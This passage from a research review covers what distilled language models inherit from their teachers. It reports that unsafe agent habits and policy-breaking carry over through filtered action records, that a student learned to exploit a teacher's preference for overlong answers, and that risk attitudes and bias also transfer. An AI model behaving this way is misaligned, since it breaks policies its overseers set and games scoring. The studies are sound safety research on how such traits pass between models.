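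The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, and almost absent when that teacher's student was Granite. The students' refusals on HarmBench showed no consistent effect, but the two Qwen teachers hardly differed on that test, so there was little difference for the students to inherit.

About 2% of the tokens, those where the two teachers would have chosen different words, accounted for much of the transfer. Leaving them out of the loss reduced the gap between Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points and between Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Accuracy did not fall significantly. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the gap.

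Later safety training helped only when it used pairs of better and worse answers. With this training, the Granite student of the risk-accepting teacher made safe choices 65.5% of the time, up from 28.1%, while its score on held-out science questions fell by 1.6 points. A student of the unmodified teacher reached 72.5% after the same training. Fine-tuning on safety examples lowered the first student's safe choices to 4.1% and reduced its accuracy by 26.7 points.

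A company experiment found no transfer of a different trait, political censorship. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then asked DeepSeek, the original GPT-OSS model and the student about politically sensitive events in China, such as the Great Leap Forward famine, and similar events elsewhere, such as the Holodomor. Four models from other companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. DeepSeek's answers about China scored 45.5 points higher than its answers about other countries. The gap was 0.4 points for the original GPT-OSS model and −1.4 for the student.

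CTGT, the company behind the study, sells models of this kind, so it benefits from a reassuring result. The experiment was also a weak test of transfer. A version of GPT-OSS trained on its own corrected reasoning did just as well at finance, so the student may have learned little from DeepSeek. The teacher and student also came from different model families, and financial problems rarely involve anything a model would censor.

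The two results are compatible. A willingness to accept risk may affect many small word choices, while censorship of a few topics may have no effect on text about other subjects. If the training text avoids the censored topics, a developer can reasonably expect the student not to inherit the censorship, but the student may still inherit the teacher's general attitude to risk.

Agents need particular care because they act on such attitudes. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that, after students trained on filtered records of a teacher's actions, their unsafe habits rose by 34.3 points in one setting and were 20.0 points above the control in another. Results varied widely between training runs, so a single safe student is poor evidence that the teacher's records are safe.

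### Copied mistakes and biases

Students pick up a teacher's visible mistakes more predictably than its hidden traits. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) compared a sound teacher with one that tended to break a policy after a series of correct decisions. The researchers kept only the actions from both teachers' records, so nothing else differed. In these tests, students of the sound teacher never broke the policy, while students of the flawed one usually did.

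A student can also pick up a flaw in how its teacher scores text. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a Qwen3 teacher gave higher scores to overlong, repetitive answers, and its student learned to produce them without learning to reason as the teacher did. Another teacher gave higher scores to short, correct answers, and its student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points.

Few studies have directly measured the factual errors a student copies from its teacher. The riddle experiment by Tian and colleagues suggests that such copying occurs, since the distilled student was about as accurate as its teacher and far less accurate than a student trained on correct labels. As with voting, the errors a teacher makes consistently are the most likely to survive.

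The evidence on social bias is more direct, though the source of the bias is unclear. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that, with neutral prompts, distilled reasoning models agreed with stereotypes 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for instruction-tuned models, and produced toxic text 20.3% of the time, compared with 17.7%. However, the distilled models leaked less private information. When the prompt included three examples that encouraged leaks, they leaked it 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the instruction-tuned models. The paper suggests that students inherit or amplify their teachers' biases, but a student could also become more biased by losing the effects of earlier training against stereotypes. Testing the teacher and the student's original model on the same prompts would help distinguish these explanations.
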